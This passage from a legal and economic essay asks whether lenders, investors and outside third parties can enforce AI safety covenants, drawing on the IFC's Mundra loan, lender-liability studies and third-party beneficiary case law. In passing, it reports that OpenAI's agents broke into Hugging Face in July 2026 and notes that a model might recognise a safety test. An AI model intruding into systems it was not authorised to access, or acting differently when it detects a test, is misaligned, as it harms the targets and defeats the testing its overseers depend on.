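The two sides also disagreed about displacement. The IFC argued that the channel couldn't have displaced anyone because more families were living on the sandbar than before. CAO estimated from satellite images that the discharge channel had taken about 500 metres of the sandbar. The images also suggested that people had lived and dried fish on some of the land taken for the two channels.

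A lender can avoid enforcing a condition by reading it so narrowly that it finds no breach. For outsiders the result is much the same as a waiver, but the lender doesn't have to write a waiver letter or admit that anything went wrong. If the IFC had been a private bank with no ombudsman, the public would probably have seen only a loan with strict environmental terms and no recorded breach.

CAO did credit the IFC with one success. Before committing the money, the IFC used its influence to make sure the plant's own emissions would meet its overall guidelines.

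### How the lender responded

The IFC's policy on breaches was to work with the borrower first and, if that failed, to "exercise remedies when appropriate." This left the IFC to decide whether a remedy was ever appropriate. CAO could publish its findings but couldn't order the IFC to do anything.

Accounts of the IFC's reaction to the audit differ. In a factsheet, IFC (2014) said it had welcomed the audit's good-practice suggestions and agreed an action plan with CAO. EarthRights International (2021), the group that represented the villagers in court, says management rejected most of the findings and ignored others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a ten-item plan and a letter disputing some of CAO's conclusions. CAO found the plan insufficient in January 2015 and again in February 2017. It had wanted quick remedies worked out with the families, but the plan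 consisted largely of technical studies.

The plan did lead to some improvements. According to CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025), the company upgraded its coal conveyor, installed sprinklers to control dust and prepared a livelihood plan for 24 people who fish on foot. The IFC did most of what it had promised on studies, but the studies didn't resolve the problems identified in the audit. CAO found no evidence that the company had ever assessed the combined effect of its plant and surrounding industry, which it had agreed to do as part of an expansion that never went ahead.

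The company repaid the loan early, in September 2018, and the IFC has taken no further action on the audit since. CAO closed the case in September 2025 and called the IFC's response inadequate. After a visit that March, its staff judged that the plant was probably responsible for several problems residents reported, including severe erosion near the discharge channel and coal dust on nearby land. They also thought most of the residents' concerns probably stemmed from the whole industrial zone, which contains another large coal plant and one of India's biggest private ports.

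The Asian Development Bank, which also financed the plant, did somewhat more. After its review panel found in 2015 that the bank had broken its safeguard policies, the board approved remedies. By 2018 the panel reported some progress but also significant remaining gaps, particularly in access to the fishing grounds.

The IFC's patience was defensible. Calling in the loan would have ended its say over the plant, as the company's early repayment did, and the company might have found another lender with weaker standards. Negotiating may have looked like the better choice each year. But a lender that never intends to call in its loan has little leverage, and after a decade of negotiation CAO couldn't establish that the IFC's plan had achieved its aims.

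### Seven years in court without a ruling on the loan terms

Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, sued the IFC in Washington in 2015 together with other fishermen and farmers, the fishworkers' association and a village government. Most of their claims were for torts, such as negligence and nuisance, which don't depend on a contract. They also claimed breach of contract as third-party beneficiaries of the environmental terms in the loan. They sued the lender, which could have enforced those terms, rather than the power company that had promised to comply with them.

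The IFC said it was immune. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, and courts in Washington had interpreted this as the almost absolute immunity that governments had in 1945. The trial judge dismissed the case on that ground in 2016 without ruling on the IFC's other arguments.

The appeal in 2017 depended partly on the IFC's charter, which seems to let people sue it. The D.C. Circuit followed an earlier case that had read the same words narrowly. On that reading, the IFC gives up its immunity only towards people who would otherwise refuse to deal with it, such as borrowers and bondholders. The loan didn't need the villagers' agreement, so they had no bargaining power with the IFC. The judges said this would be true even if the villagers were third-party beneficiaries, "a point we do not address."

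The villagers argued that their lawsuit would only hold the IFC to conditions it had written itself. The judges worried that every loan the IFC made in a developing country could lead to a lawsuit in Washington. They also thought that an organisation would be less willing to investigate itself if plaintiffs could use the results against it. Later events give this second concern some support, since CAO finished a draft of its last monitoring report in early 2019 and held it back because of the litigation.

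The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2019. It held that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which doesn't cover certain commercial activity in the United States. The trial judge dismissed the villagers' case again in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). It held that the case was essentially about building and operating a plant in India, not the lending decisions made in Washington, and it applied this reasoning to the contract claim as well. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case a second time on 25 April 2022, as SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022) records.

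No court decided whether the villagers could enforce the loan terms. In a statement published by EarthRights International (2022), Bharat Patel of the fishworkers' association said the final decision "does not mean IFC is innocent." He was right, though the decision doesn't mean the IFC was liable either. Commercial banks don't have this kind of immunity, so one that lent to an AI developer would need another defence.

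### When the law makes lenders and owners pay

The pollution at Mundra cost the IFC little, and the company repaid its loan in full. US law has at times made lenders pay for their borrowers' pollution, and economists have studied what happened when it stopped doing so.

Under the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of toxic sites, a party that played a small part in the pollution may have to pay for the whole cleanup, which cost an average of $30 million in the mid-1990s. In 1990 a federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia said that a lender holding a factory as collateral could be liable if it merely had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled waste. Congress removed that test in 1996, and after that only lenders closely involved in running the borrower's business could be liable.

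Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used this change to measure lenders' effect on pollution. He compared factories in the three states where lenders' liability fell the most with factories in the rest of the country, before and after 1996. He used data from environmental regulators and confidential census records to follow individual chemicals at each factory.

On-site pollution rose by 13.7% in the three states relative to the comparison group, and factories became about 17.5% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. Factories didn't produce more, so higher output doesn't explain the change. Smokestack emissions, which the Superfund rules didn't cover, stayed the same. The effect was larger for firms with heavy debts, for firms close to bankruptcy and for the most toxic chemicals, as one would expect if lenders had been using their influence where they stood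 to lose the most. Employment at the affected firms rose by about 2%, which suggests that the lenders' earlier pressure had kept employment lower.

Banks had noticed the old rule. The American Bankers Association estimated in the early 1990s that three quarters of banks had changed how they lent to businesses such as petrol stations because of environmental hazards. The association had an interest in making the rule look burdensome, but its estimate fits Bellon's results.

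The study's main weakness is that the change affected only three neighbouring states, so some other regional development could have contributed to the results. Bellon checked a dozen measures of state economies, taxes and public finances and found no sign of this. Regulators had also tried to protect lenders in 1992, which may have changed some banks' behaviour before the law did. Bellon lacked good data on the firms' loans, so he had to infer the lenders' influence from pollution records.

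A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%, whereas the earlier version found a 36.6% drop in efforts to reduce pollution during production. The two measures may differ, but the gap is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The later version also reports that lenders with more liability charged more for loans, which gave firms a financial reason to become cleaner, and may have monitored borrowers by lending for shorter periods. Lenders can influence borrowers in these ways without suing them over a covenant.

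Pat Akey and Ian Appel found a similar pattern among corporate owners. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some regional courts had already limited parents' liability, so the ruling gave new protection to some parents and changed little for others. Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from both groups' subsidiaries before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection, apparently because the subsidiaries spent less on pollution control rather than because they produced more.

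Their result is harder to apply to contracts because, as Bellon points out, a parent company has formal control over its subsidiary and knows more about it than a lender knows about a borrower. The parent can order a cleanup, but most shareholders in an AI developer can't order a safety test.

The two studies support the view that counterparties are passive mainly because outside harm costs them little. The same kinds of lenders and owners, dealing with the same kinds of factories, seem to have tolerated more pollution once the law reduced their share of the cost (s in the enforcement formula). This would be surprising if lenders were unable to influence their borrowers.

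### How more liability can cause more accidents

In a model Rohan Pitchford published in 1995, making lenders liable for accidents instead leads borrowers to take less care. The lender can't see how careful the borrower is, so it can't make care a condition of the loan. An accident bankrupts the borrower. Lenders compete with each other, so they charge just enough to cover their expected losses. If they are liable for accidents, they demand a higher repayment from borrowers that have no accident, so borrowers gain less by being careful.

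In a hypothetical example, a company borrows $100 million for a project that will be worth $150 million if there is no accident, and nothing if there is. The chance of an accident is 10%, or 5% if the company spends $1.8 million on precautions.

- **The lender has no liability.** It needs a repayment of about $105 million to break even if it expects the company to be careful. The company keeps about $45 million if all goes well. Cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth about $2.2 million to it, so it pays for the precautions.
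- **The lender must pay $200 million after an accident.** It now needs a repayment of about $116 million, even if it expects care. The company keeps only $34 million, and the precautions are worth $1.7 million to it. It skips them, and the chance of an accident doubles to 10%.

In the second case the lender would foresee this and charge even more, about $133 million, which would leave the company with still less to lose. Liability would make the lender care about accidents, as intended, but the lender would pass the cost to the company, the only party that could prevent them.

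If the lender can check the precautions, the result reverses. With $200 million of liability and its loan at stake, it would gain far more than $1.8 million from the lower risk and would insist on the spending. Other models that Bellon reviews rely on this monitoring effect. His data suggest that it outweighed Pitchford's effect for factories near the change in the law, though it may not do so elsewhere.

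If a lender becomes liable because it could have controlled the borrower, it may also avoid acquiring that control and leave safety terms out of the loan. The 1996 law addressed this by allowing lenders to write, monitor and enforce environmental covenants without becoming liable as a result. Without a similar protection, a rule meant to encourage lenders to AI companies to include safety terms might discourage them from doing so.

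### What carries over to AI

There is much less public evidence about AI counterparties. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have given OpenAI's investors, lenders or large customers grounds to demand information, withhold money or end a contract. Any of them could have done so privately under a confidential contract, so here too public silence is weak evidence that none did. An investor would also have had a reason to keep quiet, since publicising its complaint might lower the value of its stake.

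The pollution studies are most relevant to AI harms that happen fairly often and have a measurable cost, such as break-ins or fraud. A lender to hundreds of factories regularly sees spills and cleanup bills, so it can learn which borrowers are risky and charge them more. Lenders to AI developers could eventually do the same for common incidents. But they have no comparable record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a bank that can't estimate a risk may ignore it or refuse to lend.

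A large bank can pay a $30 million cleanup bill in full, but it can't cover the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe. Liability could still change its behaviour. Suppose the bank in the earlier example had to pay up to $20 billion of other people's losses and believed the test would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected gain from enforcing the testing covenant would rise from $1 million to $21 million, well above the $5 million cost. The gain would be no larger for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the bank would still pay at most $20 billion of other people's losses.

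Lenders could monitor factories partly because companies had to report their toxic releases to the government. A bank would find it much harder to judge whether an AI developer had tested a model properly, especially if the model could recognise the test. This makes Pitchford's result more plausible for AI than for factories, at least until someone can verify safety work independently. His mechanism would be weaker for a developer with little debt, because higher loan repayments would barely change how much the developer had to lose.

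A developer with little debt can also end its obligations to a lender by repaying the loan. Coastal Gujarat Power kept running its plant after it repaid the IFC, and its environmental promises to the IFC ended with the debt or soon after. If a $1 billion loan to Anthropic required testing before a model's release and allowed early repayment, the company could repay the bank from its cash reserve and release the model untested.

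## When outsiders can sue on someone else's contract

The villagers at Mundra claimed to be third-party beneficiaries of the plant's loan agreement, but no court ruled on that claim. Anyone making a similar claim over a safety term in an AI developer's contract would have to meet several conditions. The outsider must sue a party that promised to do what wasn't done. The contracting parties must have intended the outsider to have a right, and the outsider must belong to a group that a court can identify. The right must still exist, since the parties can usually cancel it without the beneficiary's consent until it vests. Finally, the party being sued must have no defence.

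### From one creditor to a general rule

American law on this subject grew out of *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), a New York case about a $300 loan. Holly lent Fox the money in 1857 and mentioned that he owed Lawrence the same sum. Fox promised to pay Lawrence the next day but didn't. Lawrence had taken no part in the deal, but a jury awarded him the money with interest, and the state's highest court upheld the award. In the majority opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries*, the judge reasoned that Fox had received good value for his promise and therefore owed Lawrence the money as plainly as if Holly had given it to Fox to pass on.

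Lawrence was one known person with a fixed claim. Courts have since struggled with outsiders who are harder to identify. Many judges now follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that doesn't bind them. Under its section 302, an outsider is an intended beneficiary if giving the outsider a right to performance is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties." Either the performance must also pay a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the promisee intends to give the outsider the benefit. Anyone else who would gain from the contract is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue.

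*Broadcast Contracting* (Geis 2012) gives an example of an outsider who could not sue. In 1982 the referee James Bain called a doubtful foul that lost the University of Iowa's basketball team a championship. A local shop then sold a T-shirt showing a man with a noose around his neck and the caption "James Bain Fan Club." Bain sued, and the shop countersued for nearly $200,000 in lost sales of championship souvenirs, claiming to be a beneficiary of his contract with the league. The Iowa courts rejected the claim. The shop may well have lost money, but neither Bain nor the league had signed the contract to help it.

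Few cases are that easy. Geis found more than a thousand court opinions on third-party beneficiaries from a ten-year period, and he calls judges' methods for identifying these beneficiaries a messy mix.

### The promise that Wal-Mart didn't make

The workers who sued Wal-Mart over conditions at its suppliers seemed to have a strong case, because the company had written its labour standards with people like them in mind. It wrote the standards in 1992 and included them in its contracts with foreign factories. Suppliers had to follow local law and industry practice on pay, hours, child labour, forced labour and discrimination. Under the heading "Right of Inspection," the contracts stated that Wal-Mart or its agent "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection," to monitor the standards. Wal-Mart could cancel orders from any factory that broke the rules or refused to admit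 inspectors.

Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua brought the suit in 2005. They alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, that workers were often coached on what to tell auditors, and that inspectors were pressured to write good reports about bad factories. They also alleged that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the standards. *Considering Others* (2016), a chapter in a book on well-known contract disputes, reports that the company was meanwhile telling the public that it was in effect the law enforcement agent in countries with lax enforcement.

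Gould (2009) wrote the opinion in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* for a panel of three appeal judges. The trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the panel had to assume that the allegations were true, but it still rejected every claim.

The workers first argued that Wal-Mart had promised its suppliers to monitor them, and that this promise was for the workers' benefit. Gould read the inspection paragraph as reserving a right for Wal-Mart to inspect. The paragraph set out what would happen to a supplier that broke the standards but attached no consequence to a failure by Wal-Mart to inspect. The workers therefore had no promise to enforce. The words "will undertake" sound like a promise, but a factory has little reason to bargain for inspections of itself, and Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* also calls the court's reading sensible.

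The workers' other contract argument relied on the suppliers' promises to maintain decent conditions. Gould replied that the suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart. A beneficiary can ordinarily sue only the party that made the promise, which here was the suppliers. The Mundra villagers, who sued the lender, would probably have met the same objection.

The claims that didn't depend on a contract failed too. Wal-Mart didn't control the workers' daily tasks, so it wasn't their employer. Its inspections were voluntary, so it had no duty to the workers to do them carefully. And its link to the workers was too remote for them to claim a share of its profits.

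The public therefore has no contract claim against a passive bank unless the bank promised to act. A well-advised bank won't make that promise. Its lawyers will write that it "may" inspect the developer's test records, so an outsider who wants to enforce the testing duty will have to sue the developer.

### What the parties must have intended

California has a stricter and clearer version of the intention test, which matters because several leading AI developers have their headquarters there. Sharmalee Goonewardene said that her employer, a travel company, had underpaid her, and she sued both the employer and ADP, the firm that ran its payroll. As Cantil-Sakauye explained in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), an outsider in California has to establish three things:

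1. The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
2. A motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit the outsider. It isn't enough that they knew the outsider would gain.
3. Letting the outsider sue is consistent with the aims of the contract and with what the parties could reasonably expect.

The state's Supreme Court held that Goonewardene failed the second requirement because employers hire payroll firms for their own convenience. She failed the third because, if such suits were allowed, ADP would have had to defend itself in every wage dispute and would have passed the cost on to employers through higher fees. To apply the third requirement, a judge decides whether the outsider's suit would fit what the parties were trying to achieve, even if they didn't think about lawsuits when they signed.

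In a 2024 opinion published by the California Courts, an appeal court applied the same test to the supermarket chain Ralphs. Ralphs wanted to use the arbitration clause in the terms that a shopper had accepted from Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The court refused because helping Ralphs was not a motivating purpose of the shopper's contract with Instacart.

For a bank loan with a testing covenant, an outsider can easily meet the first requirement, because testing a model for help with bioweapons benefits nearly everyone. Whether the outsider meets the second depends on why the bank asked for the covenant. If internal emails show that the bank was worried about its money, the benefit to the public was only incidental. The outsider would have a much stronger case if the contract gave public protection as the reason. Even then, the developer could argue under the third requirement that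 the bank expected to decide when to excuse a breach, and that lawsuits by outsiders would take that decision away from the bank.

An outsider who gets this far must also belong to a recognisable group. The contract doesn't have to name anyone, according to California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 301. Third-Party Beneficiary*. Geis gives the example that if his contract with his university gave rights to all students in his current contract law class, a court could easily tell who had them, but if it gave rights to "my students," the court would have to decide whether former students counted. By this standard, a safety term for the benefit of humanity would be quite precise, and the difficulty would instead be the number of possible claimants.

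### Why the general public usually loses

In the 1920s the Rensselaer Water Company had a contract to supply water to a city in New York, including water for fire hydrants at $42.50 a year each. A fire in a building spread to the H.R. Moch Company's warehouse. According to Moch, the water company knew of the fire but didn't supply enough pressure to put it out, and the warehouse burned down.

In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals accepted that, in a broad sense, every sensible city contract is for the public's benefit. But to sue on one, a member of the public had to show that the water company had agreed to compensate individuals if it failed to perform. Cardozo thought this unlikely because the company would then have to pay "though the whole city is laid low." He refused to assume that anyone would take on such a large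 risk for such a small fee.

The same reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI developer. Suppose a bank takes half a percentage point off the interest rate on a $1 billion loan in return for a testing covenant. The developer saves $5 million a year. A court is unlikely to infer that the developer also agreed to pay the victims of a $100 billion catastrophe.

*Moch* concerned a whole city, but in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (Wright, 1974), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by a group of no more than 2,017 people. In January 1969, three companies signed contracts to convert a disused jail in Los Angeles into factories and give 1,600 jobs to local residents whom the government had certified as disadvantaged. The jobs were to last at least a year and include training. The government paid the companies about $1.25 million. According to the residents, the companies provided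 276 jobs and wrongfully ended 229 of them.

The residents asked for a year's minimum wages for each missing job, plus $1,000 for the lost training, and lost by four votes to three. Chief Justice Wright agreed that the government had intended them to benefit. But it had meant to improve a neighbourhood, and he found no sign that it wanted to give individuals a right to damages. He saw the contracts as evidence against such a right, because they left disputes to a government official and required the companies to refund a fixed sum for each job they failed to provide. Lawsuits by residents would have bypassed the official and made the companies pay much more than they had agreed to risk.

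Twelve war veterans had won a similar case in California in 1954, against a builder who received scarce materials from the government and used them for substandard houses. Wright distinguished that case because the law behind the builder's agreement allowed the government to obtain compensation for the buyers. Bruce, in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies*, a law review article on the decision, took this as proof that courts needed more workable criteria. The distinction is narrow, since a promise of a year's work to a person with a government certificate seems at least as personal as a promise to build houses properly for veterans in general.

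Section 313 of the Restatement sets a separate rule for government contracts. A company that serves the public under such a contract doesn't owe members of the public damages for the consequences of its failures unless the contract provides for this. The company can also be liable if the government would itself be liable to them and a direct suit would be consistent with both the contract and the law authorizing it.

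The US Supreme Court added another reason for refusing such claims in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug manufacturers had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they could charge clinics serving poor patients. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these clinics, claimed that the manufacturers had overcharged it. The agreements only repeated duties set out in a statute, which Congress had left the department to enforce. The court held that the county therefore couldn't enforce those duties by suing on the contract. Thousands of separate lawsuits would also have made it harder for the department to run the scheme consistently.

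*Astra* suggests that copying AI legislation into government contracts may not let outsiders enforce it. California's SB 53, for example, lets only the state's attorney general seek penalties. If a state agency bought an AI system under a contract that merely repeated the developer's duties under that law, a judge could treat a citizen's suit on the contract as an attempt to avoid that limit. The suit would be harder to dismiss on this ground if the contract went further than the statute.

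In *Third Party Beneficiaries and Contractual Networks*, Schwartz and Scott found that outsiders tend to win when the parties could probably have priced their claims and when the outsiders lost a lot by relying on the contract. Courts refuse relief when the parties could identify the type of person who might benefit but not everyone likely to be in the group. Schwartz and Scott think courts protect outsiders less often than they should. On their findings, the potential victims of an AI catastrophe are very badly placed, because nobody can price their claims with confidence and few of them will have known about the covenant, let alone changed their plans because of it.

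But the plaintiffs in *Moch*, *Socoma* and *Astra* all sued for money. The fear of ruinous liability and the objection that nobody priced the risk mostly disappear if the outsider asks only for an order that the developer run the test before release. In the running example, the test costs $40 million, and a court could reasonably assume that the developer expected to pay for it. The suit could still interfere with public enforcement, and the bank would still lose control over its own contract.

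An order of this kind would also let outsiders insist on a safety test before anyone was hurt, which the law of negligence usually doesn't. People whom a developer injures may have a negligence claim with or without a contract, but they normally can't sue until the injury has happened.

### Cancelling the right, and defences against it

An outsider who has a right under someone else's contract can still lose it. The first Restatement, completed in 1932, generally protected outsiders whom the parties had meant to favour with a gift or a right to sue. Many courts rejected that position, and section 311 of the second Restatement reversed it. The parties can now change or cancel the outsider's right unless their contract rules this out from the start. They lose this power if, before hearing of the change, the outsider does one of three things:

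- materially changes position in justified reliance on the promise;
- sues to enforce it;
- accepts it at the request of one of the parties.

An 1872 California statute allows an outsider to enforce a contract "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it."

The promisor can also raise most of the defences against the outsider that it would have had against the promisee. If the bank obtained the developer's signature by fraud, the developer can raise the fraud against outsiders as well as the bank. If the bank agreed to lend $1 billion and advanced only half, that breach might release the developer from the testing duty, and the public would lose its protection.

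### England and Germany

English law long refused, with few exceptions, to let outsiders sue, which is why Mrs Beswick had to rely on her position as administrator of her husband's estate. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider may now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. They may also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract as a whole shows that the parties didn't intend them to be able to enforce it. In both cases the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. A widow in Mrs Beswick's position could probably sue the nephew directly today.

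The second route looks more generous than California's test, because once a term purports to benefit someone, the promisor must show that the parties didn't want that person to enforce it. The difference may be slight in practice, because most commercial parties seemed to contract out of the Act routinely, according to *Contract in Favour of a Third Party* (Vogenauer, 2012).

German law also lets the parties give an outsider a right to performance. Its courts have developed a separate doctrine of contracts with protective effect for third parties, under which the outsider can't demand performance but the promisor owes them the same duty of care that it owes the promisee. In a well-known 1976 case, a fourteen-year-old girl slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while shopping with her mother. It was too late for her to bring an ordinary injury claim, but the court let her rely on the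 shop's duty to her mother, who was about to buy from it.

Vogenauer notes that the limits of the doctrine are unsettled, and that English courts manage without it because injured outsiders can usually sue in tort. German courts have generally asked whether the outsider was exposed to the promisor's work in much the same way as the promisee, whether the promisee had an interest in protecting the outsider, and whether the promisor could see this. The employees of a business that uses an AI system might qualify if the system injured them, but strangers on another continent almost certainly wouldn't. The doctrine also compensates people after an injury, so it wouldn't help anyone stop the release of an untested system.

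### Granting the right on purpose

Geis complains that scholars and teachers treat this part of contract law as a postscript, and that most textbooks leave it to the end. He considers it a powerful tool because a company can use it deliberately to bind itself to a large group of people at once. The company makes a promise to a willing counterparty and names the group that may enforce it. Geis calls this broadcast contracting.

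His main example is a certification mark that the law professors Ian Ayres and Jennifer Gerarda Brown created in the 2000s, when federal law was not yet understood to ban employment discrimination against gay people. Any employer could use the mark for free if it signed a contract promising not to discriminate on the basis of sexual orientation. Ayres and Brown gave up their own right to enforce the promise and gave that right to everyone who could have sued under a bill then before Congress, including job applicants. An employer could have made the same promise to its staff in their employment contracts, but it had no contract with applicants.

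The design suits a company that wants people to believe a promise it might later be tempted to break. When Anthropic removed the language implying a pause from its scaling policy, nobody outside the company could challenge the change in court. A developer that wanted to rule out such a change could make the commitment in a contract and let outsiders enforce it. But such a commitment can easily be weakened. Employers could cancel Ayres and Brown's contract at any time, and while people with existing claims could still sue, future applicants lost their protection.

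Geis would have courts recognise outsiders' rights only where the contract grants them explicitly. People who rely on vague wording could then no longer win, but the general public rarely wins those cases anyway. Parties who want to give outsiders a right could be more confident that courts would enforce it. This looks like a good trade for AI safety terms, provided that someone can persuade developers to grant the right explicitly.

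### A safety clause put through the tests

Suppose the bank's loan agreement is governed by California law and contains this clause:

> The Borrower shall not release a new AI model until Laboratory X has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons and has sent its report to the Lender.

The developer then announces that it will release a model without the test, the bank does nothing, and a resident of San Francisco goes to court.

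**The contract doesn't mention the public.** The developer makes a clear promise in the clause, so the resident avoids the problem that defeated the Wal-Mart workers. But the report goes only to the bank, and the developer will argue that the bank wanted to protect its loan. The resident will probably lose for failing to show that benefiting the public was a motivating purpose of the contract.

The public's interest might still count if the bank itself sued. Ben-Shahar's *Nonparty Interests in Contract Law* shows that courts sometimes consider people outside a contract when they choose a remedy. In one leading case, a Delaware court ordered a company to complete a merger partly because of the effect on workers and communities. A judge might likewise be more willing to order the safety test because lives were at stake, but only if someone with a right to sue brought the case.

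**The contract excludes outsiders.** The parties add a sentence: "No one except the Borrower and the Lender may enforce this agreement." Section 302 of the Restatement begins with "Unless otherwise agreed," so the parties may do this, and courts usually enforce the exclusion. The resident loses even if the agreement elsewhere describes public safety as the purpose of the clause.

Clauses of this type are common in all kinds of commercial contracts, and lawyers often include them out of habit. They protect a developer from claims by people it has never heard of, and they let a bank keep the power to waive a breach. The public can therefore end up without a right to sue even if neither party is hostile to safety. Anyone who wants the public to have that right must notice the standard wording and have it removed or qualified.

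**The contract expressly includes outsiders.** Suppose the parties write: "Any resident of California may enforce this clause by asking a court to prevent the release until the test is complete, but may not claim damages." A resident belongs to a defined group, and the parties have stated their intention to let that group sue. Because the clause excludes damages, it also avoids the crushing liability that worried Cardozo. If the developer has no defence and the right still exists, the resident should win in a state court. A federal court would also require a concrete injury, and a small change in the risk of a catastrophe might not count as one.

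Even this version might not lead to a lawsuit. In the running example, skipping the test causes $100 million of expected harm. If all of it fell on California's roughly 39 million residents, each would lose about $2.50 on average, while enforcing the clause would cost $5 million. A resident has far less to gain from enforcement than the bank does. An advocacy group might sue, but it would need to know that the clause existed and that the developer was about to break it.

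### How an amendment removes an express grant

The bank and the developer sign the version with the express grant on 1 March and keep the agreement confidential. In May the developer finds that the test will delay a profitable release. On 1 June the parties sign an amendment that deletes the clause, and on 5 June the developer releases the model untested. A newspaper obtains the original agreement a week later, and the resident sues.

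The resident loses because the developer no longer owed anyone a test on 5 June. The parties could remove the clause because the resident hadn't yet relied on it, accepted it or sued on it, and could hardly have done so without knowing about it. Keeping the clause secret therefore protects the parties' power to amend it and also hides any breach.

Publishing the agreement would help, though how much depends on the law that governs it. The English Act of 1999 makes it easier for outsiders to protect their rights, since they can do so by telling the promisor that they accept the term.

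| What the resident does before the amendment | Right under the Restatement | Right under the English Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lost | Lost |
| Writes to the developer, unasked, to accept the right | Lost | Protected |
| Accepts the right at the developer's request | Protected | Protected |
| Makes costly plans in reasonable reliance on the clause | Protected | Protected if the developer knew of the reliance or should have foreseen it |
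| Sues to enforce the clause | Protected | Probably protected, since suing communicates acceptance |

Reliance will be rare, because most people wouldn't act differently if they knew about the clause. A city that put off buying emergency medical supplies because of it might qualify. The protection in the English column is also limited, because the Act lets the parties include a term in the original contract that allows them to amend it without the outsider's consent, and a cautious developer would ask for such a term.

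The parties can instead make the grant irrevocable. Geis supports letting them cancel an outsider's right unless they clearly gave up that power at the start. But if a safety clause gave every Californian an irrevocable right, the parties would need the agreement of 39 million people to change it, even if Laboratory X closed or a better test came along. They could avoid this by requiring the consent of a single named body, but that body would need its own reason to refuse a change.

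## Trading safety terms for price or access

A developer that finds a test expensive can offer its bank a fee, a higher interest rate or more business in return for dropping the covenant that requires it. Both can gain, because most of the harm that the test would have prevented falls on other people.

### When two parties gain by dropping a term

Whether the bank would sue over a breach depends on the cost of the dispute, as in the enforcement formula. Whether it would sell the covenant depends on what the test costs the developer. Dropping the test saves the developer G and raises the expected harm by Δp·H, of which the bank and the developer bear only the shares s and d. Together they gain from dropping the term if

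G > (s + d)·Δp·H.

In the base example, the test prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs $40 million, and the bank bears 1% of the harm. If the developer expects to bear none of it, dropping the test saves the developer $40 million and costs the bank $1 million, so they have $39 million to share. If the developer pays the bank $10 million to drop the test, the bank gains $9 million and the developer gains $30 million, while outsiders lose $99 million in expectation.

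| Developer's share of harm (d) | Expected harm the two parties bear | Their joint gain from dropping the test | Outsiders' expected loss if they drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 million | $39 million | $99 million |
| 10% | $11 million | $29 million | $89 million |
| 25% | $26 million | $14 million | $74 million |
| 45% | $46 million | None; they would lose $6 million | $54 million, but the test survives |

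A developer that bears more than 40% of the harm would run the test even without a covenant, and if it bears less than 39%, the parties would trade the covenant away. The covenant therefore makes a difference only if the developer's share is between 39% and 40%. The width of that range equals the bank's own share of the harm, which is small for almost any lender.

A counterparty willing to enforce a safety term may still agree to waive it for a payment. The bank that had to pay up to $20 billion of other people's losses had $21 million at stake in the test, which was enough to make it sue, but it would accept $25 million to waive the requirement. An investor who would give up five cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm would also enforce the covenant, but would waive it for a little over $6 million. To refuse every price the developer could afford, the investor would have to be willing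 to give up about 39 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm. An altruist might reasonably take the fee if they would spend it on a better way of protecting the public.

Even a bank that would never sue can charge a developer for a waiver. Without one, the bank may be able to withhold the next instalment of the loan, and the breach may count as a default under the developer's other loans.

### Coase and the people missing from the table

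In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase described a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will agree on the arrangement worth most to them jointly, whichever one the law favours. If a fence costs less than the lost crops, one of them will pay for it. The result is efficient because the rancher and the farmer bear all the consequences between them.

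If a bank and an AI developer agree to drop a safety test from their contract, outsiders stand to lose $99 million. The outsiders would gain by paying the two parties $50 million to keep the test, and the parties would gain by accepting. But nobody can arrange the payment, because if the harm fell evenly on eight billion people, each would have little more than a cent at stake.

Much of Coase's article is about the costs of bargaining, and he used the case without them as a starting point. His reasoning also supports many waivers, because the bank and the developer would rightly drop a test that costs more than the harm it prevents. But they would just as readily drop the test that prevents $100 million of harm, so the public can't infer from a waiver whether the test was worth having.

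### Developers that can't pay for the harm, and those that can

The developer's assets limit its share d, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court orders. A company with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, even if it causes $100 million of harm, so it takes less care than it would if it had to pay in full. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

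A start-up worth $5 billion could bear at most 5% of a $100 billion harm, and the bank would bear another 1%. A $40 million test would therefore spare the two parties only $6 million in expected losses, so they would drop it.

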